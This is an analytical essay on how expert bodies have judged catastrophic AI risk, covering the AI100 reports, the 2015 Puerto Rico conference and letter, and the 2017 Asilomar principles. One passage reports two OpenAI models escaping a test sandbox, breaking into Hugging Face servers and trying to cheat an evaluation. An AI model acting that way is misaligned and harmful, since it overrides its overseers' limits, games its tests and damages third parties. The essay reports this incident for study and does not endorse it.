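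Setting aside the most optimistic and pessimistic positions was reasonable for most of the report. The panel had little time, and a promise to cure all disease isn't much help to someone who wants to know how hospitals will use AI in ten years. But the policy works badly for catastrophic risk. The view that AI could end humanity is pessimistic by definition, so a panel that excludes pessimistic views from the start can't count its lack of concern as a finding. To do that, its members would have had to examine the pessimists' arguments and explain where they fail. The policy also excluded the most enthusiastic forecasts, some of which were more accurate about language models than the moderate ones.

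The two chairs also distinguished specialised AI from a "general purpose AI" capability that engineers could put into any device to make it more intelligent. The second, they wrote, "remains science fiction". They thought the public overestimated machines by generalising from one skill to another. In their example, people assume that a machine able to drive a car could also learn to fold laundry, but the two tasks require very different algorithms.

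The panel was narrow because it had been put together in haste, so the Standing Committee had added more members from the social sciences and humanities and was planning a more inclusive process for the next report. The chairs also expected later panels to take up military uses and to work more internationally.

### The 2021 report

The second panel, led by Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, called its report *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*. Littman told Brown's student newspaper, The Brown Daily Herald, that it reflected a shift in public conversation from excitement about the technology to concern about whether people would use it fairly and ethically (*AI100 report hones in on latest social ethical issues around artificial intelligence*, 2021). In the same article, Steven Sloman summed up the main message as the "mixed reception that AI is having in society".

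Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI’s promises and perils* presented the findings similarly, saying that the field had reached a turning point and that people now had to pay attention to everyday applications and their abuse. These dangers came from how people use existing tools, and they had become much more visible since 2016.

By this time AI100 had also changed its method. Instead of studying a theme such as city life, the panel answered 12 standing questions about AI's advances, opportunities, dangers and effects on society, which every later panel would answer again. The question about dangers matters most for catastrophic risk, because a Standing Committee can no longer keep the subject off the agenda by choosing a narrow theme. A panel could still decide that the most pressing dangers are all ordinary ones, but readers would be able to see that judgment.

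The 2021 panel, writing the year before ChatGPT came out, doubted that AI would easily acquire common-sense reasoning, the everyday understanding that lets people see that a glass will break if it falls. If machines lack common sense, human-level AI is probably far away, and so is any catastrophe that depends on it.

### The 2026 report

The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI*, is 127 pages long. It came out a little late, as Stanford HAI's *Mike Wooldridge* (2026), a notice for a talk by the panel's chair, had given October as the release date. Wooldridge led a panel of 12, including Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker, according to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026). Another member is Iyad Rahwan, whom the Max Planck Society interviewed about the findings in *AI has become a major force shaping our world*.

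Smith (2026) reproduces the panel's 12 main conclusions in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. The tenth comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk: "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". The rest of that conclusion is that existing ethical concerns need more attention than ever. This is a vague summary of expert opinion on extreme risk. "Emerging" could mean that a danger has begun to do damage or only that researchers have seen its first signs, and the conclusion includes no probability or date.

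In its sixth conclusion, which is more specific, the panel called cybersecurity a major area of risk for the abuse of AI and a possible area in which powerful AI systems "might cause real-world harms". It therefore treated misuse by people and damage done by AI systems themselves as separate problems. The panel also reported that AI systems had found serious security flaws in code.

In its article on the report, Infobae describes a case of the second kind. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models. Nobody had told them to do this. According to Infobae, they were trying to cheat on the evaluation.

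This was not full loss of control, which requires that people can't stop the system. But it casts doubt on the reasoning of the 2016 panel, whose members felt safe because no machine had long-term goals of its own. As far as anyone knows, the models that attacked Hugging Face didn't need such goals. They were pursuing a short-term task from their developers, in a way the developers hadn't intended and would have forbidden.

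Most of the evidence in the report concerns harm that has already happened. Infobae gives several of the figures:

- Americans lost almost $21 billion to internet crime and fraud in 2025, by the FBI's count, 26% more than the year before. The panel put much of the increase down to AI.
- Fake intimate images made without consent rose by 1,600% between 2023 and 2025.
- In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2025, people could hand a task to an AI with only a general goal, such as making more money. The share who behaved honestly fell from 95% to as low as 12%.

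The *Nature* result is the most interesting of these for long-term risk. People who would not cheat in person may let a machine cheat for them if the instructions are vague enough. If the same is true in companies and armies, the people in charge of a powerful system may not be eager to correct it when it breaks the rules in their favour. The laboratory result is still far from showing that this would lead to a catastrophe.

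Two of the panel's other conclusions suggest different answers about how soon more capable systems might arrive. The panel thought that scaling, the main source of progress since 2021, was running short of new high-quality data and that computing power for the leading models cost too much. It expected the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. But it also wrote that progress over the five years had been unprecedented and that, if the pace held, the next five would be just as surprising. Both can be true if the new methods work as well as scaling did. Constantin quotes the panel's warning that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it".

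The panel also found that governments mostly discuss AI as a matter of national security and agree little with one another, which would make a joint response to a global danger harder. It wrote that the public had little say in how companies develop AI, and it wanted societies to decide the technology's direction collectively. Infobae adds Pew Research Center figures showing that 56% of the experts surveyed and 17% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. AI100 recruits its panels from experts, the more hopeful of the two groups.

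### Did later panels revisit the earlier ones?

After a single meeting, nobody is responsible for checking five years later whether its conclusions were right, and nobody can correct a mistake in who was invited. A standing body can return to what it omitted, ask new people the same question, and keep collecting data in the meantime. Horvitz had this in mind in 2014, when he suggested that panels ask how well experts had predicted past advances in AI. The first Standing Committee hoped that the 2016 report would be useful for its failures as well as its successes.

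AI100 has done some of this. The clearest case is military AI, which the first panel left out and the Standing Committee expected later panels to consider. The 2026 panel devoted one of its 12 conclusions to it, writing that it had gone from speculation to "a transformative force in active conflicts". It is harder to tell whether AI100 has met the wish for a more international study. The chair and at least one other member of the 2026 panel work in Europe, and Smith describes the group as international, but the first panel also had three members from outside the United States.

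Smith writes that the 2026 panel also compared developments since 2021 with its predecessor's assessments. *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*, an article from the Vietnamese outlet SVVN, reported that large language models had proved the 2021 panel's doubts about common sense wrong. It isn't clear whether that is the 2026 panel's verdict or the journalist's. Wooldridge told reporters that nobody had foreseen how well such models would work or how fast they would spread. The panel wrote that "few people" predicted it, which is more accurate, since some researchers did bet on scaling.

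The 2018 remark about science fiction has held up no better. Wooldridge said in a statement that "powerful general purpose AI tools" had gone from speculation to everyday reality since 2021. The earlier chairs, Grosz and Stone, meant something slightly different, an ability that would make any device intelligent, including laundry robots. Chatbots that write essays and computer code still don't have that ability. But Grosz and Stone had also said that AI applications relied on specialised methods for each domain, and a single language model now does many of the jobs that used to need separate systems.

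The 2016 sentence about an imminent threat isn't directly comparable with the later answers, because the first panel was answering a question about cities. The systematic comparison starts with 2021, when the standing questions were already in use, so AI100 has at most two comparable answers on catastrophic risk after twelve years. It is also hard to tell why the tone changed. New people may account for part of the difference, since neither Wooldridge nor any of the four colleagues named above sat on the 2016 panel. The world had also changed a great deal, and I.J. Good's old worry looked less remote once AI companies were using their own models to write much of their code.

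Members of AI100 started the AI Index to provide data between reports. It tracks activity in the field, technical progress and effects on society, and Grosz and Stone describe it as a complement to the five-yearly studies. Its first steering committee included Yoav Shoham, from AI100's Standing Committee, and Erik Brynjolfsson, from the 2016 panel. The index has since become an independent project at HAI, and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is the ninth edition. Its chapters cover subjects such as research, the economy, medicine, policy and public opinion. One chapter is on responsible AI, but none has catastrophic risk as its main subject. An index can't count catastrophes that haven't happened, but it can track the abilities that would make one possible.

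The five-year interval is a weakness for a subject that moves this fast. ChatGPT, the one-sentence statement on extinction and the first government-appointed panels all came between the second and third reports, so no Study Panel could respond while the debate was most intense. The interval does suit the first panel's forecasts, which run to 2030, because the next panel, due in 2031, will be the first that can check them over the whole period.

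## What happened at the Puerto Rico conference of 2015?

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought about 80 people to San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a long weekend of talks on the future of AI. The participants issued no verdict on catastrophic risk, but most signed an open letter that recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of other people signed it later. AAAI's 2009 panel had wanted scientists to reassure the public, but one of its chairs told the meeting that many of his colleagues had since changed their minds.

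### How the organisers got AI researchers to come

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had founded the institute in spring 2014 with his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. None of the five was a leading AI researcher. Tegmark writes in *Life 3.0* (2017) that about thirty people at a brainstorming session at his house that March broadly agreed that the first big goal should be to make AI safety research mainstream. He describes the conference as part of a campaign to do this. The organisers therefore knew roughly what result they wanted before anyone arrived, which is a reason to be cautious about Tegmark's account of how well it went.

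The organisers expected famous researchers to be wary of an invitation from strangers to discuss a controversial topic. They therefore banned journalists, booked a beach resort in January, made attendance free and chose "the most non-alarmist title" they could think of, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Stuart Russell agreed to help, and through him they recruited other well-known researchers to the organising committee.

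The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the committee's 11 members. They included Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the 2009 panel; Francesca Rossi, who later organised AAAI's second panel; and DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google had bought DeepMind a year earlier. Tallinn paid for the meeting, with support from the institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, both of which he had co-founded.

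The discussions took place under the Chatham House Rule, which normally lets people repeat what they heard as long as they don't reveal who said it. The organisers applied a stricter version and promised not to share anyone's talk or statements without permission. Outsiders therefore depend on the slides that speakers agreed to post and on what participants wrote afterwards.

### The programme

After a morning of overview talks on Saturday 3 January, the participants spent three hours on each of four themes. A typical session had a few 20-minute talks and then a panel discussion. In the early afternoons, people could talk in small groups on the beach.

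- Economics. Andrew McAfee of MIT, James Manyika of McKinsey and Michael Osborne of Oxford discussed how to gain from AI without too much damage to the labour market.
- Human-level AI. Hassabis, Tom Mitchell and Dileep George of the start-up Vicarious considered whether it would happen, when, and by what route, such as engineering or copying a human brain in software.
- Intelligence explosion. The speakers were Selman, Tallinn, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX.
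- Law and ethics. A psychologist, an ethicist and a lawyer spoke, and the questions ranged from liability for accidents to criminal and military uses of AI.

Only the session on the intelligence explosion was mainly about catastrophic risk. Selman was the only working AI researcher among its four speakers, and the other three already took the danger seriously. They included Vernor Vinge, whose ideas the 2009 panel had assessed without including him, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years arguing that advanced AI was dangerous.

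### Who attended

The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) contains biographies of 77 people, and the caption of the group photograph names seven more. Horvitz and Peter Norvig, though on the committee, appear in neither, so they probably didn't attend. By a count of the biographies:

- About 25 people were AI researchers or computer scientists, from Tom Dietterich, then AAAI's president, to doctoral students.
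- Eleven worked for Google, including DeepMind. One was Google's general counsel and another a manager in its public policy team.
- About 20 worked for, were associated with or had helped to found one of four organisations that study threats to humanity's future: the institute itself, the Cambridge centre, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California.
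- Five came from economics, business research or consulting, and three were lawyers.

The 77 attendees included philosophers, neuroscientists, physicists and investors. None of their biographies lists a current employer in Asia, Africa or Latin America. No attendee worked for Facebook, IBM or Baidu, although all three companies were investing in AI by then.

About a quarter of the guests already had ties to organisations concerned with catastrophic risk. The guests were far from a representative sample of AI researchers, but they came from a much broader mix of fields than the group Horvitz and Selman led in 2009.

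### What Selman and Bostrom told the meeting

Selman's slides are the best public evidence of how opinion had changed, because he had chaired the earlier panel. He wrote that the general feeling in 2009 was that AI needed careful study but that there was "no high urgency for immediate action". Five years later he saw a "change in sentiment among a good fraction" of AI researchers, because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically.

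The main reason he gave was that machine perception had started to work after more than 50 years. Researchers had developed programs for reasoning, searching and planning that had to be given a description of the surroundings. Robots could make little use of these programs because they could hardly see or hear. Even Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005, had driven around "blind", as he put it. Once computers could recognise images and speech, engineers could connect that ability to decades of existing work, which he expected to be a "game changer".

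The success of deep learning was another reason. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data to succeed. Selman pointed out that the field hadn't predicted this advance and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. This matters for the 2009 verdict because it rested largely on the intuition of a profession that had just misjudged one of its own main techniques. Selman also mentioned the unprecedented commercial interest in AI.

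"A good fraction" was his impression, not a survey result, and faster progress in vision doesn't show that machines will design better machines or escape control. He titled the talk "Intelligence Explosion: Science or Fiction?" but didn't answer the question in his slides. He also listed unknowns, such as common sense. A person who hears that a ball crashed through a table because "it" was Styrofoam knows that "it" means the table. He wasn't sure that computers would be able to work this out.

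Selman saw no consensus on what to do. He thought AI differed from the biologists' case in 1975, because their experiments carried immediate risks and could be physically contained. AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but they would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technology, since face recognition already existed and self-driving cars need autonomy. He preferred to build in safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate AI program that monitors it. He acknowledged that proofs are difficult when a system must work in new or unpredictable surroundings.

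Bostrom was more alarmed in his slides, *The Road Ahead*. They included surveys of four groups, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. He then considered the "takeoff", the time machines would need to go from human level to far beyond it. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He thought it might be "rather fast", and that "things could easily go wrong" in ways that were not obvious, but the slides didn't give a probability of catastrophe. He wanted theoretical work on how to control a superintelligence, more trust between AI developers and safety researchers, and safety experts whom companies would be able and willing to hire.

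Some people who expected superhuman AI were not worried about it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), gave what Tegmark calls a passionate defence of the view that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in evolution.

### The open letter

According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of Oxford wrote the first drafts of the letter and the attached research priorities document. The letter came out on 11 January 2015. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports over 70 initial signatories.

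The text, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and mild. The signatories observe that AI is progressing steadily and will probably affect society more and more. They recommend research on the benefits of AI as well as its capabilities, and write that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They cite the AAAI panel of 2008–09 as a forerunner, without mentioning that the panel had doubted the radical outcomes.

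The letter does not contain the words "extinction", "catastrophe", "superintelligence" or even "risk". The signatories name possible benefits, including an end to disease and poverty, but refer to the dangers only as "potential pitfalls". Researchers who feared human extinction could therefore sign it alongside those who only wanted more reliable software. Many of the field's best-known researchers signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Hinton and Bengio later warned publicly about extinction, while LeCun dismissed such warnings, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they thought about catastrophic risk in 2015.

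Journalists were less restrained, and CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* said the letter addressed concerns about AI "developing beyond human control". The letter had more than 1,000 signatories by then, and nearly 7,000 when AAAI's magazine printed it that winter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The counter on the institute's website now shows 11,251. These totals don't measure expert opinion, because the signatories included filmmakers, journalists and students, as the magazine's editor noted.

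The magazine's list of the earliest signatories is more useful. It includes 65 of the 77 people with conference biographies. Sutton, McAfee and the economist Robin Hanson are missing, though they may have signed later or chosen not to sign for reasons unrelated to the text.

### When did the researchers expect human-level AI?

The organisers asked the AI researchers at the meeting when human-level AI would have at least a 50% chance of existing. Tegmark's book gives the median answer as 2055, but the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* gives 2045 in an otherwise almost identical sentence. Both say that some researchers guessed hundreds of years or more. Neither gives the number of people who answered, and there is no good way to tell which year is right.

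The Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* makes a vaguer claim that fits both, that most of the AI researchers at the meeting put the odds above 50% for this century. This claim is only about timing, so Sutton could have given an early date and been happy about it.

### What did the meeting change?

The participants set no rules and took no position on how likely an intelligence explosion or a loss of control was. The most concrete result was Musk's pledge of $10 million for research grants. The organisers and their allies thought the larger gain was respectability. Tegmark wrote of a "remarkable consensus", and the Future of Humanity Institute was pleased that work it had long promoted had found "greater attention and acceptance in the AI community".

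They may well have judged the mood correctly, but the consensus covered very little. Tegmark himself argues that it was easy to reach because people can support modest spending on AI safety if they merely think the risk isn't negligible, just as they buy home insurance without expecting a fire. The Future of Life Institute's *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015) similarly argues that sceptics and believers both want a few bright people working on the problem, and that neither side wants panic or bans. That is probably true, but it leaves open how large the danger is.

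The most determined sceptics weren't there. Tegmark names Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Neither appears in the biographies, the photograph or the magazine's list of early signatories. Ng compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and told Tegmark that concern about AI risk could be a harmful distraction that slowed the field. Brooks told him in December 2014 that superhuman AI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime. When Tegmark emailed to ask whether he meant 99% sure, Brooks replied, "No wimpy 99%. 100%." Both accounts come from Tegmark, a fair-minded opponent, who adds that Ng does care about AI safety but expects the long-term problems to arrive later.

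The Future of Life Institute's *The AI Wars*, published in December 2015, claims that few AI researchers were worried about safety at the start of the year, "but that all changed quickly". This overstates the effect of the meeting and the year's publicity. Selman says many researchers had changed their view of the field before they reached Puerto Rico. Tegmark writes that many concerned researchers he knew had kept quiet for fear of looking alarmist. The meeting probably did more to make existing worries safe to mention than to create new ones.

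Some supporters played down the long-term danger in public. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Cambridge research centre CRASSH also published, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote that the meeting and the letter might make this "a pivotal moment" for AI. But he put human-level AI "decades away, or possibly even centuries", further off than either version of the poll suggested. He also wanted the public to have a voice in such discussions, though the meeting had excluded the press.

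### The return to Puerto Rico in 2019

The institute held another meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2019, a two-day technical workshop followed by a two-and-a-half-day conference. Gronlund (2019), in *Beneficial AGI 2019*, explains that the organisers now wanted to look further ahead, to AGI and the kind of future it should help to create. The speakers included people from Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese company Tencent, and researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind.

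In 2015 the organisers had looked for common ground, but this time they surveyed the participants and built panels around the questions that divided them most. These included whether to build superintelligence at all, who or what should be in control, and what should happen to humans. On the last morning everyone ranked a list of action items by electronic vote. Gronlund's account does not include the ranking or a joint statement.

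## How were the 23 Asilomar principles of 2017 agreed, and what did agreement mean?

Two years after the Puerto Rico conference, the Future of Life Institute invited a larger group to the Asilomar conference grounds in California to agree on a text. They produced 23 principles, five of them about the long-term future of AI, including one that mentions "catastrophic or existential risks". The organisers kept a principle only if at least 90% of participants supported it. That is a high threshold for each principle, but it doesn't show how many people supported the whole list. Some principles probably passed because people with opposite views could interpret them differently.

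### The meeting

According to *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), the institute began with a two-day workshop for its grant recipients, where one panel debated whether self-improving machines would lead to a fast takeoff, a slow one or none. The main conference ran from an evening reception on 5 January 2017 to lunchtime on 8 January. At least six of the seven members of its scientific committee had also helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference: Horvitz, Selman, Rossi, Russell, Norvig and Tegmark. The sponsors included Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project.

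The caption of the group photograph and a list of people missing from it together cover 157 people, including one the institute couldn't identify. Attendance was about twice that in Puerto Rico, and some of the sceptics who had been absent there came this time. Andrew Ng spoke on a panel about work, and Yann LeCun gave a talk in the session on human-level AI, but Rodney Brooks is still not listed. Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google attended, as did Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who now run OpenAI and Anthropic. The guests from outside computing included the economist Jeffrey Sachs, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

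The speakers covered economics, human-level AI, superintelligence and law. As in Puerto Rico, each speaker decided whether the organisers could post their talk. Most agreed, so many are online. Conn's programme has no recordings of the breakout sessions, where participants argued about the principles.

### How the organisers built the list

Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) gives the procedure:

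1. The organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and made a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology.
2. They boiled this down to a set of draft principles by looking for overlaps and simplifying.
3. Before the conference they surveyed the people who were coming, who suggested improvements and additional principles. The organisers then revised the draft substantially.
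4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised list. They improved some principles, added several, and in some cases wrote competing versions of the same one.
5. The organisers surveyed all the attendees to find out how much support each version of each principle had.
6. They adopted 23 principles, each with the support of at least 90% of the participants.

The 2017 process was more careful than the one behind the Puerto Rico letter, which three people drafted for others to sign. Participants saw the text in advance and could add to it. They also answered a survey, whereas the biologists of 1975 had raised their hands in front of their colleagues.

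The discussion was also quick. Conn's programme sets aside four hours for breakout sessions, two on the Friday and two on the Saturday, which would have given a group covering all 23 principles about ten minutes for each. Groups may have divided the list between them, in which case nobody discussed all of it. According to Gizmodo, the discussions were often contentious.

The organisers also controlled the starting point. Participants could change the draft, but they mostly reacted to ideas that several earlier groups had put forward. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended and signed, thought this was a strength. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he compared the list to a meta-analysis of proposals from Stanford, the White House and the engineering association IEEE, and said the field needed someone to consolidate them.

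### What the organisers left out of their account

The institute's account doesn't give the number of people who answered the final survey, the question they were asked, the score of each principle, or the principles and versions that failed. None of this seems to be available elsewhere.

The number of respondents matters because "90% of participants" might mean 90% of those who replied. If 80 of the 157 had answered, 72 votes would have been enough, which is less than half of the people at the meeting. The wording of the question matters because "support" could mean anything from strong agreement to not minding. It is also unclear whether the organisers chose the 90% threshold before or after they saw the scores. If they chose it afterwards, they could have set it just low enough to include every principle they wanted to keep, though there is no evidence that they did.

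The most useful missing item is the list of rejected principles, which would show where the field disagreed. If, for example, 70% had wanted outside inspectors for the most advanced AI systems and 30% had not, policymakers would have learned more from that result than from another principle that nearly everyone accepted.

A later survey shows how much organisers can publish without naming anyone. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) reports that 51 of the 92 experts invited from AI companies, universities and civil society groups replied, a response rate of 55%. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed with 50 statements about what AI companies should do. For some statements, such as one on assessing risks before releasing a system, 98% of respondents agreed, or 50 people.

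### What 90% for each principle implies about the whole list

If 100 people vote and each principle passes with exactly 90 votes, ten people reject each one. A different ten could reject each principle, so the number of people certain to support all of them falls by ten with each principle added. At least 80 people must support both of the first two principles, and at least ten must support all of the first nine. With ten principles, there may be nobody who supports them all.

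Each of the 23 Asilomar principles needed the agreement of at least 90% of attendees. The full list could therefore have passed even if every attendee had rejected at least one principle and the average attendee had rejected 2.3.

That is the worst case. In the best case, the same ten people reject every principle and the other 90 accept all 23. Between these extremes, objections might be independent, meaning that someone who rejects one principle is neither more nor less likely to reject another. About 9% of people (0.9²³) would then support all 23.

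| Number of principles, each with 90% support | Share who support all of them: worst case | If objections are independent | Best case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 9 | 10% | 39% | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 23 | 0% | 9% | 90% |

The real share of participants who supported all 23 principles was probably well above 9%. Objections tend to cluster, since a person who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy would probably dislike several of the long-term principles. Many principles must have scored far more than 90%. Lin asked Conn "Who can object to the safety one?", and it is hard to imagine many people voting against safe AI. If every principle had 97% support and objections were independent, about half of the participants would have supported the full list. At 99%, the figure would be 79%. Without the scores, nobody can say which of these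 figures is closest.

The threshold is more informative when applied only to the five long-term principles. If everyone voted, at least half of the participants must have supported all five, which is a substantial result for a group that included several well-known sceptics.

### What the five long-term principles commit people to

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has five principles on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on what the organisers called "longer-term issues". Only three of the 23 contain the word "must", and two of those are in the long-term group. These are the five:

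- **Capability Caution.** Because there is no consensus, signatories agree to avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". They can no longer claim with confidence that human-level AI is impossible. The year before, AI100's first panel had written that superhuman robots were probably not even possible, which is hard to square with this principle. But a signatory doesn't have to think that such machines are likely, or that they will arrive soon.
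- **Importance.** Signatories accept that advanced AI could bring about "a profound change in the history of life on Earth", and that people should plan for it with "commensurate care and resources". Someone who thinks the chance of such a change is 1% can sign this, because "could" covers 1%. The wording sets no minimum for the resources.
- **Risks.** Signatories agree that people must plan for and reduce the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact. Expected impact usually means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A signatory who puts the probability at practically zero therefore has to do practically nothing.
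- **Recursive Self-Improvement.** This deals with the intelligence explosion. Systems that people design to improve or copy themselves, in a way that could lead to a rapid increase in their quality or number, must be subject to "strict safety and control measures". Signatories don't have to oppose building such systems, and nobody has to decide in advance what counts as strict. A system that picked up the ability without its designers' intending it would fall outside the wording.
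- **Common Good.** Signatories agree that people should develop superintelligence only in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals" and for all humanity, not for one state or organisation. On paper this is the most demanding of the five, since it rules out a national or corporate race for advantage. In practice any company can claim that its product will benefit everyone.

The Asilomar principles used stronger language than earlier expert statements. In 2009 the AAAI panel had wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, and the later Puerto Rico letter contained neither "risk" nor "superintelligence". In 2017 a group that included Selman, one of the AAAI panel's two chairs, adopted a list containing the word "existential". The list's commitments were much weaker than its language. Nobody who agreed to it had to estimate a probability, stop any work or spend any particular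 sum.

Lin called Common Good perhaps the most ambitious principle on the list and doubted that people could find a common set of values to apply it with. He also worried about the word "commensurate" in the Risks principle. He imagined a catastrophe that would affect everyone but had only a 0.000001 percent chance of happening, and said that such large numbers would break an expected-value calculation.

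How much effort the Risks principle requires depends on whom you count. A 0.000001 percent chance of human extinction is one in 100 million. Multiplied by eight billion living people, it comes to 80 expected deaths, which would justify some spending but not a global emergency. If you also count a quadrillion people who might live in the future, it comes to ten million expected deaths, and the risk would outrank most problems in the world today. Two people could sign the principle and disagree about the right budget by a factor of more than 100,000 without either of them breaking it.

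The other eighteen principles relate less directly to catastrophe. Under Race Avoidance, teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Under Value Alignment, developers should design highly autonomous systems so that people can be sure the systems' goals match human values. Under Human Control, people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", which would allow them to delegate everything if they chose.

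### Why loose wording had an advantage

The groups sometimes wrote several versions of one principle, and the organisers then measured the support for each. They presumably kept the version with the most support, a method that favours vague wording.

In an invented example, one group proposes that nobody may run a self-improving system until an independent inspector has approved it, and another proposes that such systems need strict controls. Everyone who wants inspectors can accept the second proposal, since inspection is a strict control, and so can people who would rather leave the controls to each company. If 70% of participants want inspectors, the first proposal falls short of the 90% support that Asilomar required, while the second passes easily. Readers of the final list then can't tell that a large majority wanted something stronger.

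The 90% rule adds to the advantage of vague wording, because a small minority can block a sentence whose precise wording it dislikes. A principle with three versions also had three chances to pass. Vague wording can lose votes too, for example from people who think an empty sentence is worse than none, but this probably matters less in a friendly meeting with a deadline.

Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, defended loose wording. When Gizmodo asked him about the first principle, which calls for "beneficial intelligence", he replied, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways". He wanted developers to think about the consequences of their tools instead of only making them stronger and faster, and a loose goal can prompt such thinking at an early stage. Lin was less comfortable, telling Gizmodo that people at Asilomar had talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but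 had hardly discussed what those values were.

Capability Caution is the best test case because two people who signed it explained why. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the institute that he agreed with it because a scientist shouldn't make unjustified assumptions, but added that "this principle bothers me". He thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, which he considered a distraction from job losses and from terrorists who might use AI to kill people. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took almost the opposite view. He compared AI safety with cryptography, where researchers prepare for the worst case, and wanted people to assume that AI would become "maximally capable".

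So one signatory accepted the principle despite its apparent message and another because of it, but a survey would count both as supporters. Yampolskiy's advice is itself a strong assumption about the upper limit of AI, though he meant it as a rule for planning, not a prediction.

Weld's case doesn't fit the explanation perfectly. Capability Caution is fairly precise, and he was worried about the message he thought readers would take from it, which a survey of the wording can't measure. To its credit, the institute published his reservation next to the principles.

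Scott Alexander, a blogger who attended, noticed something similar in the conference as a whole. He wrote afterwards that it had created common knowledge that everybody thought research on aligning AI's goals was valuable, and that this effect didn't entirely depend on whether everybody really thought so. An opinion is common knowledge when people share it, know that the others share it, and know that the others know this too. A researcher with private doubts who watches famous colleagues applaud a call to take AI safety seriously may conclude that the argument is over and keep quiet.

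Alexander thought the meeting was a great success at normalising the subject, and he noticed that some researchers who were publicly sceptical of superintelligence had come. He was describing the mood, however, and the survey was separate. People who fill in a form alone have less reason to follow the crowd, at least if the form is anonymous, and the organisers don't mention in their account whether this one was. Still, the same pressure had worked in the other direction before 2015, when worried researchers kept quiet for fear of looking alarmist.

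The organisers claimed less for the principles than many people who later cited them did. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), they hoped the list would provide material for "vigorous discussion" and "aspirational goals". The meeting was meant to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision. Lin answered that "there is no AI community", because the field was made up of programmers, engineers, statisticians and others who lacked a common training or code of ethics.

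### Should invited experts write the rules?

Blue and Hogan object to the whole exercise. They think that the institute borrowed the Asilomar name and format for three purposes:

- to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future from catastrophe should be a priority now
- to set the agenda before the public could take part
- to keep control of AI in the hands of the companies that build it

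The best evidence against the format comes from people who had used it. Twenty-five years after the biologists' conference, many of its organisers went to an anniversary meeting that also included lawyers, philosophers and historians. Those present agreed that the original model was no longer appropriate, partly because commercial interests had created conflicts. Berg wrote in 2008 that publicly funded scientists should work out regulation with the public as early as possible, and that once corporate scientists dominated research "it will simply be too late". By that standard the 2017 meeting had a problem from the start, because Google, Facebook, Apple, IBM, Baidu and OpenAI all had people on the programme, and Musk, one of the sponsors, had co-founded OpenAI.

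Blue and Hogan also point out that the biologists dealt with laboratory hazards they understood, while the AI conference considered dangers that nobody had seen. Meanwhile automated systems were already causing harms such as discrimination and surveillance.

Some of their factual claims are wrong. They write that over 1,000 people attended, but Conn's list has 157 names, so they may have meant "over 100". They name Meredith Whittaker among the critics of the AI industry who were conspicuously absent, but she is in the group photograph. Kate Crawford, whose book *Atlas of AI* they cite on environmental damage, sat on the panel about law, and her biography in Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* describes her research on discrimination by data systems. The other critics they name, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Joy Buolamwini, are not on the list.

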